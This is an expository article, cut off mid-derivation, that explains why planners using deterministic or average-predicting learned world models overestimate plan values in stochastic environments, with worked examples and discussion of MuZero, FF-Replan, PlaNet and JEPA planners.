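# Deterministic learned models in stochastic environments and overoptimistic planning

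## What does it mean to plan with a model that predicts one future?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings, usually a neural network that predicts what happens after each action. They can then plan by trying out actions in the model and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Many of the best-known learned models return exactly one prediction per action. One prediction is enough in chess, where a move has only one result. In backgammon, or on a road with other drivers, the same action in the same situation can lead to several results, and a plan's predicted value can exceed the return the agent gets on average by carrying it out. This gap is called optimism.

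### Returns, values and the order of operations

At each step, the agent is in a state $s$, which describes the situation, and takes an action $a$. The environment then produces an outcome, which consists of a numerical reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes, and $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of each one. The agent chooses the action but can't control which of the possible outcomes occurs.

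The return is the sum of the rewards that one episode (one game, say, or one drive) actually collected. Most systems discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The return from a single episode depends partly on luck, and much of the overoptimism in planning comes from treating that return as the value.

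The best achievable value of a state satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\big]$$

For each action, the sum covers every possible outcome, adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state and weighting the result by the outcome's probability. The maximum then compares these averages across actions. Averaging comes first because the agent commits to an action before chance determines the outcome.

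Suppose an agent can take a sure 20, or call heads or tails on a fair coin and collect 30 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. Each call is worth 15 on average, so the equation gives $\max(20, 15, 15) = 20$. Reversing the order of operations means finding the best payoff for each outcome and then averaging. The best choice is to call heads if the coin lands heads and tails if it lands tails, so both maxima are 30 and their average is 30. That value is correct for an agent that sees the coin before choosing, but 10 too high for one that must choose first. For any payoffs, an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so reversing the order can raise the estimate but never lower it.

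### What a learned model returns

An agent rarely knows $p$ in advance, so it estimates a model from recorded experience. Recent work often calls this a "world model", which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. This definition does not specify what the model should predict when several outcomes are possible.

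Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, distinguish three answers. A distribution model returns the probability of every possible next state and reward. That is all a planner could want, but it gets large very quickly: for a state that consists of $m$ numbers, the mean of the distribution takes $m$ numbers, the second moment $m \times m$, the next $m \times m \times m$. A sample model returns one possible next state, drawn at random with the right frequency, so that asking again can give a different answer. Its output stays small, but a planner needs many draws to get a fair picture of what might happen. An expectation model returns the average next state and the average reward. It is compact and gives the same answer every time, and it throws information away. In an example from Wan and colleagues, an action switches on one or the other of two features, each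 with probability one half and never both together. The average is one half for each, and the "never both" has vanished. (They point out that a further feature which records "both on" would restore it.)

A deterministic model is any learned model that returns exactly one next state, or one internal state, for each state and action. Expectation models are deterministic, and engineers often build one unintentionally. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a network that outputs a single next state and trains on squared error learns the mean of the possible next states, which may be a state that never occurs. Dyna-Q, a classic planning algorithm, instead keeps a table of the last next state observed for each state and action and treats that entry as certain. For a coin toss, the network would return something halfway between heads and tails, and the table would return whichever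 side came up last, so neither would represent both outcomes as possible.

Modern models mostly predict latent states, which are internal vectors that represent situations, rather than screens or board positions. In the usual design, as the same survey describes it, an encoder turns an observation into a latent state $z_t$, a dynamics function $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$ predicts the next latent state given an action, and a decoder turns that state into a predicted observation. Planning on latent states is faster because the vectors are smaller than the observations, and it doesn't require a decoder. TD-MPC2, a control system that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers, has no decoder. It is trained to bring each predicted latent state closer to the encoding of the observation that actually came next, and to predict rewards and values from the latent states.

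### Tree search and MuZero

Monte Carlo tree search plans with a model when there are too many possible futures to examine them all. It grows a tree from the current state, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the root and selects an action at every node, taking the one with the best combination of average value so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried and to which a learned policy assigns high probability. When the simulation reaches an action with no node below it, it expands the tree by adding a node for the resulting state. It then estimates the new state's value, in older programs by playing to the end of the game with a simple policy and in newer ones with a value network. The search uses this estimate, together with any rewards collected on the way, to update the average value of every action along the path. After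 the last simulation, the agent chooses its real action largely by how often the search visited each action at the root.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, ran this search with the rules of the game as its model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions and named the result MuZero:

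$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a first latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ computes a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$ from a latent state, which the search uses to select actions and evaluate states.

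Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its beginning with $h$, and then applies $g$ five times in a row, feeding in the actions the agent really took. At each step $k$ it compares the predictions with what the record holds:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k) \,\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the reward the agent observed and $\pi$ is the policy the tree search recommended. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari games it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The last term discourages large weights. No term in the loss requires the latent state to reproduce the screen or match the true state of the game. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it is trained to predict rewards and values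 correctly, even if it gets other things about the next state wrong. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without access to the rules, and it set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

MuZero's dynamics function $g$ returns a single latent state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues state this and leave stochastic transitions to future work. A later version, Stochastic MuZero, added chance nodes, points in the tree where the search samples the environment's outcome instead of choosing it. In the original, the search calls $g$ once when it first tries an action at a node, stores the resulting state, and reuses it on every later visit. The running averages in the tree therefore cover what the agent might do further down but not what the environment might do, because each action leads to only one state. Any averaging over outcomes has to happen inside the networks.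 The value function is meant to do this, since the quantity it approximates is the expected sum of later rewards, given the observations so far and the hypothetical actions since.

### Trajectories as text

Another family of systems has no separate dynamics function. These systems represent a recorded episode as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and turn each item into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict later items from earlier ones. The network acts as a policy when it predicts an action and as a model when it predicts a state or a reward. Decision Transformer puts a desired return into the sequence and takes the action that usually comes before such a return, while Trajectory Transformer searches over predicted continuations and keeps the best-scoring one. A sequence model can give probabilities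 to several next states, so it need not be deterministic. But a planner that uses one can still rely on a single future if its search keeps only one sequence.

### Chance, error and the ability to react

A prediction can fail because the environment is random or because the model is wrong, and the remedy depends on which. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two by whether more data would help. Uncertainty due to limited data shrinks with more observations. The survey illustrates this with a function that has no randomness. A curve fitted to three of its points is badly wrong away from the data, while one fitted to ten mostly follows the function. Randomness in the environment remains however much data there is. A thousand recorded coin tosses give a good estimate of the probability of heads, but the next toss will still be random. Hidden information, such as an opponent's cards,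 looks random to the agent, but the survey treats it separately because memory of earlier observations can recover some of it.

Model error also produces optimism, because a planner that compares thousands of plans tends to find the ones that the model overrates. A gap between predicted and actual return is therefore not enough to identify the cause. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured this gap as each plan's predicted return minus the discounted return that the agent then received. Every planner's predictions were about 2 too high at the shortest planning horizon, 10 steps, and roughly 2.4 to 2.6 too high at 30 steps. Because the planners hardly differed, the paper found no evidence that its gradient-based search exploited the model more than random sampling did. It attributed the optimism to the value function, which had been trained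 to fit an upper expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to better results.

There is one more distinction, between plans that can respond to events and plans that cannot. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions chosen in advance. A closed-loop policy picks each action after seeing the latest outcome. For two steps, the two kinds of planner solve different problems:

$$\text{open-loop: } \max_{a_0, a_1} \mathbb{E}_{s_1, s_2}[G] \qquad\qquad \text{closed-loop: } \max_{a_0} \mathbb{E}_{s_1} \max_{a_1} \mathbb{E}_{s_2}[G]$$

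The closed-loop form is the Bellman equation written out, which alternates between choosing an action and averaging over its random outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* has a worked example with the same payoffs as the coin bet, except that the random outcome comes before the call. Going down earns 20 for certain. Going up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, the payoffs are reversed. The fixed plans "up, up" and "up, down" each earn 15 on average, so the best fixed plan goes down and earns 20. An agent that goes up and observes its state before moving again earns 30 every time.

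Many controllers plan a fixed sequence of actions, carry out only the first, and then replan from the resulting state. This helps but does not fully solve the problem. In the example, replanning comes too late because the controller has already taken the first action. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) explains that, in general, such a controller will react to disturbances but scores its plans as if it won't.

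Scoring fixed plans by their true averages undervalues going up, giving it 15 when it is worth 30. A planner that scores plans this way misses opportunities, but the plan it picks earns, on average, what it predicted. It would be overoptimistic only if the predictions themselves included good luck.

In the original bet, the agent calls the coin before the toss. Suppose the planner's model predicts a single future, in which the coin lands heads. The planner compares 20 for the sure payment, 30 for calling heads and 0 for calling tails, so it calls heads with a predicted return of 30. On average it will collect 15, which is less than the payment it turned down. The planner did the arithmetic correctly, but it treated a guess that is right half the time as if the agent could choose how the coin lands. A planner that maximises over such predictions can choose a plan only because the predicted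 outcome happens to favour it, and comparing more plans gives it more chances to make this mistake.

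## When does a single predicted future overstate the value of a plan?

If the model in the coin bet had returned the average payoff of each call, the planner would have taken the sure 20 and predicted its return correctly. The error therefore depends on what the model substitutes for the random outcome, and it can be an overestimate or an underestimate.

### Two gambles

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent makes a single choice. Action 1 pays +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 pays 6 or 4 with equal probability. The expected values are 0 and 5, so the agent should take action 2. Suppose a model has the payoffs and their probabilities exactly right but returns only one payoff per action. Villaflor and colleagues work out what happens when the planner uses each action's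 best outcome. The other rows are calculated from the same payoffs, with one change for the most likely outcome.

| Payoff the model returns | Action 1 | Action 2 | Planner takes | Predicted value | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5 | action 2 | 5 | 5 |
| One random outcome | +10 or −10 | 6 or 4 | either, equally often | 7.5 on average | 2.5 |
| Best outcome | 10 | 6 | action 1 | 10 | 0 |
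| Worst outcome | −10 | 4 | action 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Most likely outcome (action 1 now pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1) | 10 | 6 or 4 | action 1 | 10 | −1 |

If the model predicts a randomly drawn outcome for each action, there are four equally likely pairs of predictions. When the draw for action 1 is +10, the planner takes action 1 and predicts 10. When it is −10, the planner takes action 2 and predicts 6 or 4. The average prediction is $(10 + 10 + 6 + 4)/4 = 7.5$, but the planner takes each action half the time, so it earns $(0 + 5)/2 = 2.5$ on average. The predictions for each action are unbiased, averaging 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The bias comes from choosing the larger of the two, and it holds only on average. If the draws are −10 and 4, for example, the planner predicts 4 and earns 5 on average.

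The best outcome produces a larger error, and Villaflor and colleagues use it to criticise the search in Trajectory Transformer.

Every outcome in the original example is equally likely, so showing the effect of predicting the most likely outcome requires different odds. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, but the model predicts +10. That prediction is right nine times out of ten, which makes it accurate by most measures but a bad basis for the decision. Predicting the most likely outcome also misses rare large rewards. If action 1 instead gave −1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, its expected value would be 9.1, and a planner using the most likely outcome would reject it.

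### Why choosing raises the estimate

Let $X_a$ be the random payoff of action $a$. Whatever happens, the largest payoff is at least as large as the payoff of any particular action, so $\max_b X_b \ge X_a$. Averaging both sides keeps the inequality, and since it holds for every action, it holds for the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

The two sides are equal only when one action is at least as good as all the others in every outcome. If action 1 gave a reward of 3 or −10, for example, action 2 would always be better, and the planner would choose correctly whichever outcomes the model predicted.

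The overestimate tends to grow with the number of options. Suppose each of $n$ actions independently gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, so each has an expected value of 0. A planner that draws one random outcome per action and chooses the best predicts 10 unless all $n$ draws are −10, so its average prediction is $10\,(1 - 2^{1-n})$. That is 5 with two actions, about 9.4 with five and 9.98 with ten.

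For plans of several steps, it helps to separate the randomness from the actions. Write the next state as $s' = f(s, a, \xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for noise that the agent can't influence. Once the noise for a whole episode is fixed, every sequence of actions has one definite return $G$. Three values then stand in a fixed order, shown here for two steps:

$$\max_{a_0, a_1} \mathbb{E}_\xi[G] \;\le\; v_*(s_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\max_{a_0, a_1} G\big]$$

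The value of the best open-loop plan is at most the value of the best closed-loop policy, which is at most the hindsight value, the amount an agent could collect if it saw all the noise before acting. The best closed-loop policy does at least as well as the best plan because a policy can ignore what it observes and follow that plan. For any particular noise, the policy takes some sequence of actions, and that sequence can't earn more than the best one for that noise.

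The best fixed plan, the best policy that reacts to what it observes, and an agent that knows the outcomes in advance can all earn different amounts on average. Suppose going down earns 40 or nothing with equal odds. Going up leads to one of two states with equal odds. In each state one move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but the good move differs between the states. The best fixed plan is to go down, which earns 20 on average. A policy that goes up, looks at the state and then moves earns 30. An agent that knew in advance whether going down would earn 40 would earn 40 half the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 35.

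When a deterministic model returns one fair draw of the noise, the planner finds the best plan for that draw, so its average prediction is the hindsight value. Its average return can't exceed $v_*$, even if it replans after every step. Its average optimism is therefore at least the hindsight value minus $v_*$. For the two gambles, this lower bound is $7.5 - 5 = 2.5$. The actual gap is 5, because the planner takes the worse action half the time, which puts its average return 2.5 below $v_*$.

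### Averages of states

The mean did no harm in the two gambles because the model averaged payoffs. Many models average next states instead, and a separate value function then evaluates the averaged state. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, gives the sign of the error:

$$v\big(\mathbb{E}[s']\big) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big] \ \text{ if } v \text{ is concave} \qquad\qquad v\big(\mathbb{E}[s']\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big] \ \text{ if } v \text{ is convex}$$

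Predicting only the average outcome overstates a plan's value where the value function is concave (curved like a hill) and understates it where the function is convex (curved like a valley). Suppose a gust pushes a drone one metre to the left or right of the centre of a landing pad with equal odds, and the value at distance $x$ from the centre is $10(1 - x^2)$. The average position is the centre, which is worth 10, but both possible positions are worth 0. If the value is instead $10x^2$, the average position is worth 0 and both possible positions are worth 10. Given a sure alternative worth 5, a planner that uses the average position would wrongly accept the gamble in the first case and wrongly refuse it in the second. A learned value function usually has both concave and convex regions, so the error can go either way.

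If the value function is linear, the error is zero. When $v(s') = \mathbf{w}^\top s'$ for some weights $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathbf{w}^\top s' \;=\; \mathbf{w}^\top \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, s'$$

and the right-hand side needs only the average next state. Wan and colleagues used this to prove that an expectation model loses nothing compared with a full distribution model when the value function is linear in the features that describe the state. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because the features themselves can be any function of the situation, including a learned one. In the extreme case there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Every value function is then linear, and the average next feature vector is simply the list of transition probabilities. The mean is exact there because it has kept the whole distribution, at the price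 of a very long vector.

The model also has to return the true average. Wan and colleagues built a two-state example in which the model was a linear function of a single feature. Planning with the best such model gave a value weight of 0.953, while learning from the real transitions gave 8.89. They showed that planning with an expectation model of unrestricted form gives the same answer as learning from the real transitions, provided that planning starts from states as often as they occur in the data.

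*Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) extends Wan and colleagues' work on evaluating a fixed policy to planners that also choose actions. Many agents store a separate value for each action in each state and take the largest as the state's value. Even if each action value is linear, the largest of them is a convex function, so the value of an averaged state can be lower than the average value of the states it combines. In the paper's counterexample, an action leads to one of two states with equal odds. In one state, action A ends the episode with 0 and action B with −5, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always get 0. In the average of the two states, each action appears to be worth −2.5, so the planner undervalues the first step by 2.5, just as an open-loop planner would. Q-learning,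 which learns directly from individual transitions, found a near-optimal policy in this example, but planning with an expectation model and action values did not.

As a remedy, Kudashkina and colleagues propose learning a linear value function for states only. When the agent has to decide, it computes $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \bar{s}(s,a)$ for each available action, where $\bar{s}$ is the average next state. This takes the average before the maximum, as in the Bellman equation. They tested the method in a small corridor where moves sometimes went the wrong way and the goal switched ends every 500 episodes, and it recovered from each switch faster than Q-learning did. They don't recommend running an expectation model forward for several steps, since later predictions would start from an average state that may never occur.

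### When ignoring the noise costs nothing

In control theory, a planner can replace every random quantity with its mean and still act optimally if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits this result to Simon (1956) and Theil (1957). The planner finds the optimal rule by first optimising as if it had perfect foresight and then substituting its best forecasts for the unknown future values.

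A one-step version shows why. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, $u$ a control that changes it, and $w$ noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The agent pays the square of the new distance plus the square of the control:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x + u + w)^2\big] + u^2 \;=\; (x + u)^2 + u^2 + \sigma^2$$

The noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected cost whatever the agent does, so the best control is $u = -x/2$ with or without it. A planner that sets $w$ to zero predicts a cost of $x^2/2$, but the average cost is $x^2/2 + \sigma^2$.

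The course notes *ECSE 506* give the general result for many steps and dimensions. With dynamics $x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t$, the expected future cost is $x_t^\top S_t x_t + \alpha_t$ and the optimal control is $u_t = -L_t x_t$. The matrices $S_t$ and $L_t$ are the same as in the problem without noise, and only the constant $\alpha_t$ depends on the noise. A planner that ignores the noise therefore underestimates the expected cost by exactly $\alpha_t$. It still chooses the optimal control, because optimism harms a decision only when it favours some actions over others, and here the error is the same for every action.

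A single predicted future can overstate the value of a plan when the noise depends on the action. Suppose a control $u$ moves the state from $x$ to $x+u+w$, where the noise $w$ has mean zero and variance $u^2$, so stronger controls are less precise. If the cost is the square of the new state plus $u^2$, the expected cost is $(x+u)^2 + 2u^2$ and the best control is $-x/3$. A planner that ignores the noise leaves out one $u^2$ and chooses $-x/2$, which is too strong.

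### FF-Replan

Researchers in automated planning, who usually give their programs the rules of the environment, ran into these errors long before learned world models became common. In 2004 they held the first international competition for problems in which actions have random effects. Most entries reasoned explicitly about probabilities, but the winner did not. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes how the winning program worked. It turned the random problem into a deterministic one, solved that with FF, a fast deterministic planner, and followed the plan until something unexpected happened. Then it planned again from there.

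Yoon and colleagues describe two ways of removing the randomness. The version that won the competition kept only the most likely effect of each action. A later version, called all-outcomes, turned every effect into a separate action and ignored the probabilities. If picking up a block sometimes fails and drops it on the table, the all-outcomes planner has an extra action that reliably puts the block on the table. FF found plans faster when it could choose such failures, so Yoon and colleagues suspect that it used them as shortcuts.

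In the competition, each planner had 30 attempts at each problem. The all-outcomes version, tested afterwards, solved all 14 of the block-stacking and delivery problems on every attempt. These problems suit replanning because a failed action delays the planner but never makes the goal unreachable. In a travel problem where each journey needed a step with a very small chance of success, the most-likely version failed all 30 attempts because the step never succeeded in its model. The all-outcomes version succeeded every time.

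Irreversible failures were much harder for both versions. In one problem, a driver could choose a route with spare tyres along the way or one without them. Both versions reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant reached it in all 30. The most-likely version could not account for the danger because it had deleted the flat tyre from its model. The all-outcomes version could choose the effect in which the tyre held when planning.

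Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the problems from the second competition, in 2006, although FF-Replan was not an official entry. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. The researchers explained that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. In some of the tyre problems where the route mattered, the planner appeared to have succeeded by luck.

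Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, describe the problems in which planning with a deterministic model can lead to a bad choice. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), there must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it follows. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make more or less likely while still heading for the goal. In their example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, while climbing down takes fewer steps but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that assumes each action has its most likely outcome treats the climb as certain to succeed, and a planner that can choose among all possible outcomes picks the successful climb, so both recommend climbing.

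Penalizing the all-outcomes planner for improbable effects fixes this example. If the penalty for each effect is the negative logarithm of its probability, climbing down adds a penalty of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and calling for help adds none. But the planner now finds the single most probable path to the goal, which may not start with the action most likely to reach it. Suppose one action can reach the goal through three effects with probability 0.3 each, and another through one effect with probability 0.5. The planner chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

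A single predicted future can still lead to the right decision if it suits the problem. In *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) discuss a larger tyre problem, the triangle tireworld, in which only one path has spares at every stop. A planner that assumes a flat tyre after every move finds the optimal policy on a map of any size. Its forecast is far too pessimistic, as in the worst-outcome row of the two gambles, but it ranks the routes correctly. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore proposed learning which outcome to keep by trying the alternatives on small versions of a problem.

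### Hindsight optimisation

Yoon and colleagues compared FF-Replan with hindsight optimisation, an older method that draws the random effects in advance, uses a deterministic planner to find the best plan for that future, and repeats this for many futures. The planner is given the random effects but can't choose them, so the method is less optimistic than the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan. For the two gambles, hindsight optimisation gives 7.5 and choosing the outcome gives 10. Yoon and colleagues note that the average over futures still underestimates the true distance to the goal.

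The planner's choice depends on how it combines the futures. Yoon and colleagues suggested recording the first action of each plan and taking the most common one. With the changed odds for action 1, that rule wrongly picks action 1, which beats action 2 in nine futures out of ten but is worth −1. Averaging the returns of each first action separately gives −1 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the planner chooses correctly.

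Averaging over sampled futures does not help with decisions that come later in the plan. In a two-step version of the coin bet, the agent first chooses between taking the sure 20 and entering the bet, then calls the coin without having seen it. Every sampled future has a winning call, and the planner finds it, so entering the bet appears to be worth 30 however many futures the planner samples. It is really worth 15. Yoon and colleagues also tried policy rollout, which simulates each first action many times and lets FF-Replan react to events as they happen instead of being given them in advance. It clearly improved on FF-Replan in a 2006 block-stacking problem with explosions.

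Deterministic replanning continued after this criticism. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) report in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* that Little and Thiebaux's work influenced the design of later competitions. PROST, which won in 2011 and 2014, used a tree search with chance nodes. Their own planner, GurobiPlan, nevertheless removes the randomness by replacing each random variable with its mean, so an event with probability 0.3 enters the calculation as the number 0.3.

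### Errors in the model itself

Inaccurate models did not cause any of these failures. FF-Replan started from the exact rules of each problem, and Villaflor and colleagues assume that the sequence model in their example predicts every possible transition correctly. Model error produces optimism in a similar way, with the error in each plan's predicted value taking the place of luck.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, present a single trace, chosen as representative, from Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The planner samples sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted final latent state is closest to the goal, and samples again near them. An expert's demonstration had a predicted cost of 4.75. The planner reduced this to 4.40, but its largest action was 2.32 times as big as the expert's. It had moved away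 from the demonstrated behaviour towards actions that the model scored too favourably. Pham and Bera then added a check on the predicted final position, a better starting guess and a limit on the size of actions. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% with the original planner to 94.8% with the complete system, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine replacing the learned model with the real environment and letting the planner try each plan there once. In a deterministic environment, the trial would give the plan's true return, so the optimism would vanish. With the two gambles, each trial would give only one random outcome, so on average the planner would still predict 7.5 and earn 2.5. More training data or penalizing plans unlike the data wouldn't change that, because the +10 that misleads the planner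 is a real and common outcome of action 1.

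## What goes wrong when a latent model is trained to predict the average future?

Expectation models are designed to predict the average next state, and networks trained on squared error learn to do the same. When such a network predicts latent states, its prediction is the average of the possible outcomes' encodings.

### How training leads to the average

Let $z'$ be the latent state that follows a given state and action, $m$ its average over outcomes, and $c$ the network's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

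$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z' - c\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert c - m\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z' - m\rVert^2$$

The prediction appears only in the first part, which is zero when the prediction $c$ equals the average $m$. The second part is the variance of the outcomes, which no prediction can reduce. More data or a larger network therefore brings the prediction closer to the average, even if no real outcome lies near that average. Letting the network output a bell curve of fixed width doesn't help, because fitting such a curve to the data amounts to minimising squared error (Huang, 2026, *MDN-VJEPA*).

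Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of the road is about to step one metre to the left or right with equal odds. An approaching car can pass one metre to the left of the middle, pass one metre to the right, or brake. Passing safely is worth 10, hitting the pedestrian −100 and braking 0. A model trained on many such encounters predicts the pedestrian's average position, the middle of the road. Both passing lines are a metre from that position, so the planner chooses the left one and predicts a value of 10. But half the time, the pedestrian steps into the car's path. The plan's expected value is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$, which is 55 less than predicted and worse than braking.

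The planner cannot tell from the predicted position that the pedestrian's movement is uncertain. The model would predict the same position for a pedestrian who is certain to stand still, and passing would be the right decision in that case. A planner given only the average position must choose the same action in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them however well it searches.

In latent space, the average may not correspond to a position. If the encoder represents "left" as $(1, 0)$ and "right" as $(0, 1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which encodes no real scene. A value function trained only on encodings of real scenes could return almost anything for it. MuZero and TD-MPC2 avoid part of this problem by training their value functions on the model's own predicted states. A value function trained this way can learn to assign −45 to the vector predicted for passing on the left.

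An encoder trained jointly with the predictor can also reduce the error by giving the two outcomes similar encodings, which shrinks the variance term. The predictions then look accurate, but the latent state no longer records which way the pedestrian went.

Some developers minimise absolute error instead, which trains the model to predict the median of each coordinate. If the pedestrian steps left 60% of the time, the median position is "left". This is a possible outcome, but the planner treats it as certain, passes on the right and hits the pedestrian 40% of the time. With more outcomes, the median can again match none of them. Suppose stepping left, stepping right and standing still are equally likely, with encodings $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Each coordinate is 0 two times out of three, so the median is $(0,0,0)$.

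### Early experiments

Ozair and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, measured how averaging affects predictions. They recorded about 101 million episodes of an agent exploring mazes in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. Whenever the agent collected an apple, the game moved it to a random place, so the next view was unpredictable. They trained a deterministic LSTM, a recurrent network, to predict each frame from the earlier ones by minimising squared error. Their other models used latent variables, which are random quantities that a model draws at each step to represent what it can't predict. Two drew continuous values. The researchers' own model drew 32 discrete codes per step, each from a list of 512 called a codebook.

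Each model received the first 16 frames of an unseen episode and produced 1,000 continuations, up to frame 128. Ozair and colleagues scored only the continuation closest to what really happened. The LSTM did significantly worse than all the latent-variable models. They attributed this to the LSTM predicting the mean of all possible outcomes.

That way of scoring favours stochastic models, because a deterministic model gives the same continuation all 1,000 times. For the pedestrian, predicting the middle gives a squared error of 1 every time. A model that picks left or right at random has an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, so on a single attempt its average error is 2, which is worse than predicting the middle. Over 1,000 attempts, its best error is almost certainly 0. The experiment is good evidence that the LSTM's predictions did not closely resemble any real future. It isn't direct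 evidence about decisions, since no agent planned with these models in DeepMind Lab, and the paper's planning experiment used chess.

Evidence about decisions came from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), which introduced PlaNet, an agent trained on six simulated control tasks using only camera images. Like the Push-T planner, PlaNet uses the cross-entropy method to refine sampled action sequences. In each of ten rounds, it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keeps the best 100. It replans after every action.

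Hafner and colleagues compared three latent models. One was purely deterministic, one drew every next latent state at random from a predicted bell curve, and the full version combined a deterministic memory with a random part. The full version came close to a planner that used the real simulator as its model. Scores on these tasks go up to 1,000:

| Task | PlaNet, combined model | Same planner, real simulator |
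|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 662 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 700 | 825 |
| Cup catch | 930 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 951 | 994 |

Hafner and colleagues published learning curves for the other two versions, but no final scores. Both did worse than the combined model on all six tasks, and the agent failed to learn without the random part.

The agent made worse decisions in this ablation, but probably not because of chance in the environment. The real simulator also returns a single future for each plan, and planning with it gave the best score in five of the six tasks. Hafner and colleagues tentatively suggested that the tasks may look random to the agent because the images don't show the full initial state, or that noise in the model may add a safety margin that makes the plans more robust. They also warned that a planner can easily exploit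 inaccuracies in a deterministic model, which would be a problem of model error rather than chance.

Even with the combined model, the planner can select action sequences because they were lucky. PlaNet scores each sequence on one sampled trajectory, so a sequence can reach the best 100 because its draw was favourable, like the gamble that paid +10 in a single draw. Averaging the best 100 sequences only reduces this effect.

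TD-MPC2 learned to control simulated robots from the benchmark suite PlaNet used, and it did so with a deterministic latent model, so PlaNet's result also doesn't hold for all such models.

### Joint-embedding models in 2025 and 2026

Many recent latent planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the encoding of a future observation without reconstructing the observation. The planner encodes an image of the goal and searches for the action sequence whose predicted final encoding is closest to the goal's. In early 2026, *VJEPA* described the existing action-conditioned JEPA models as all deterministic and trained by regression.

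If the planner measures closeness by squared distance, it is possible to say exactly what a prediction of the average leaves out. Let $m$ be the average final state $z_T$ under a plan and $g$ the encoded goal:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_T - g\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert m - g\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_T - m\rVert^2$$

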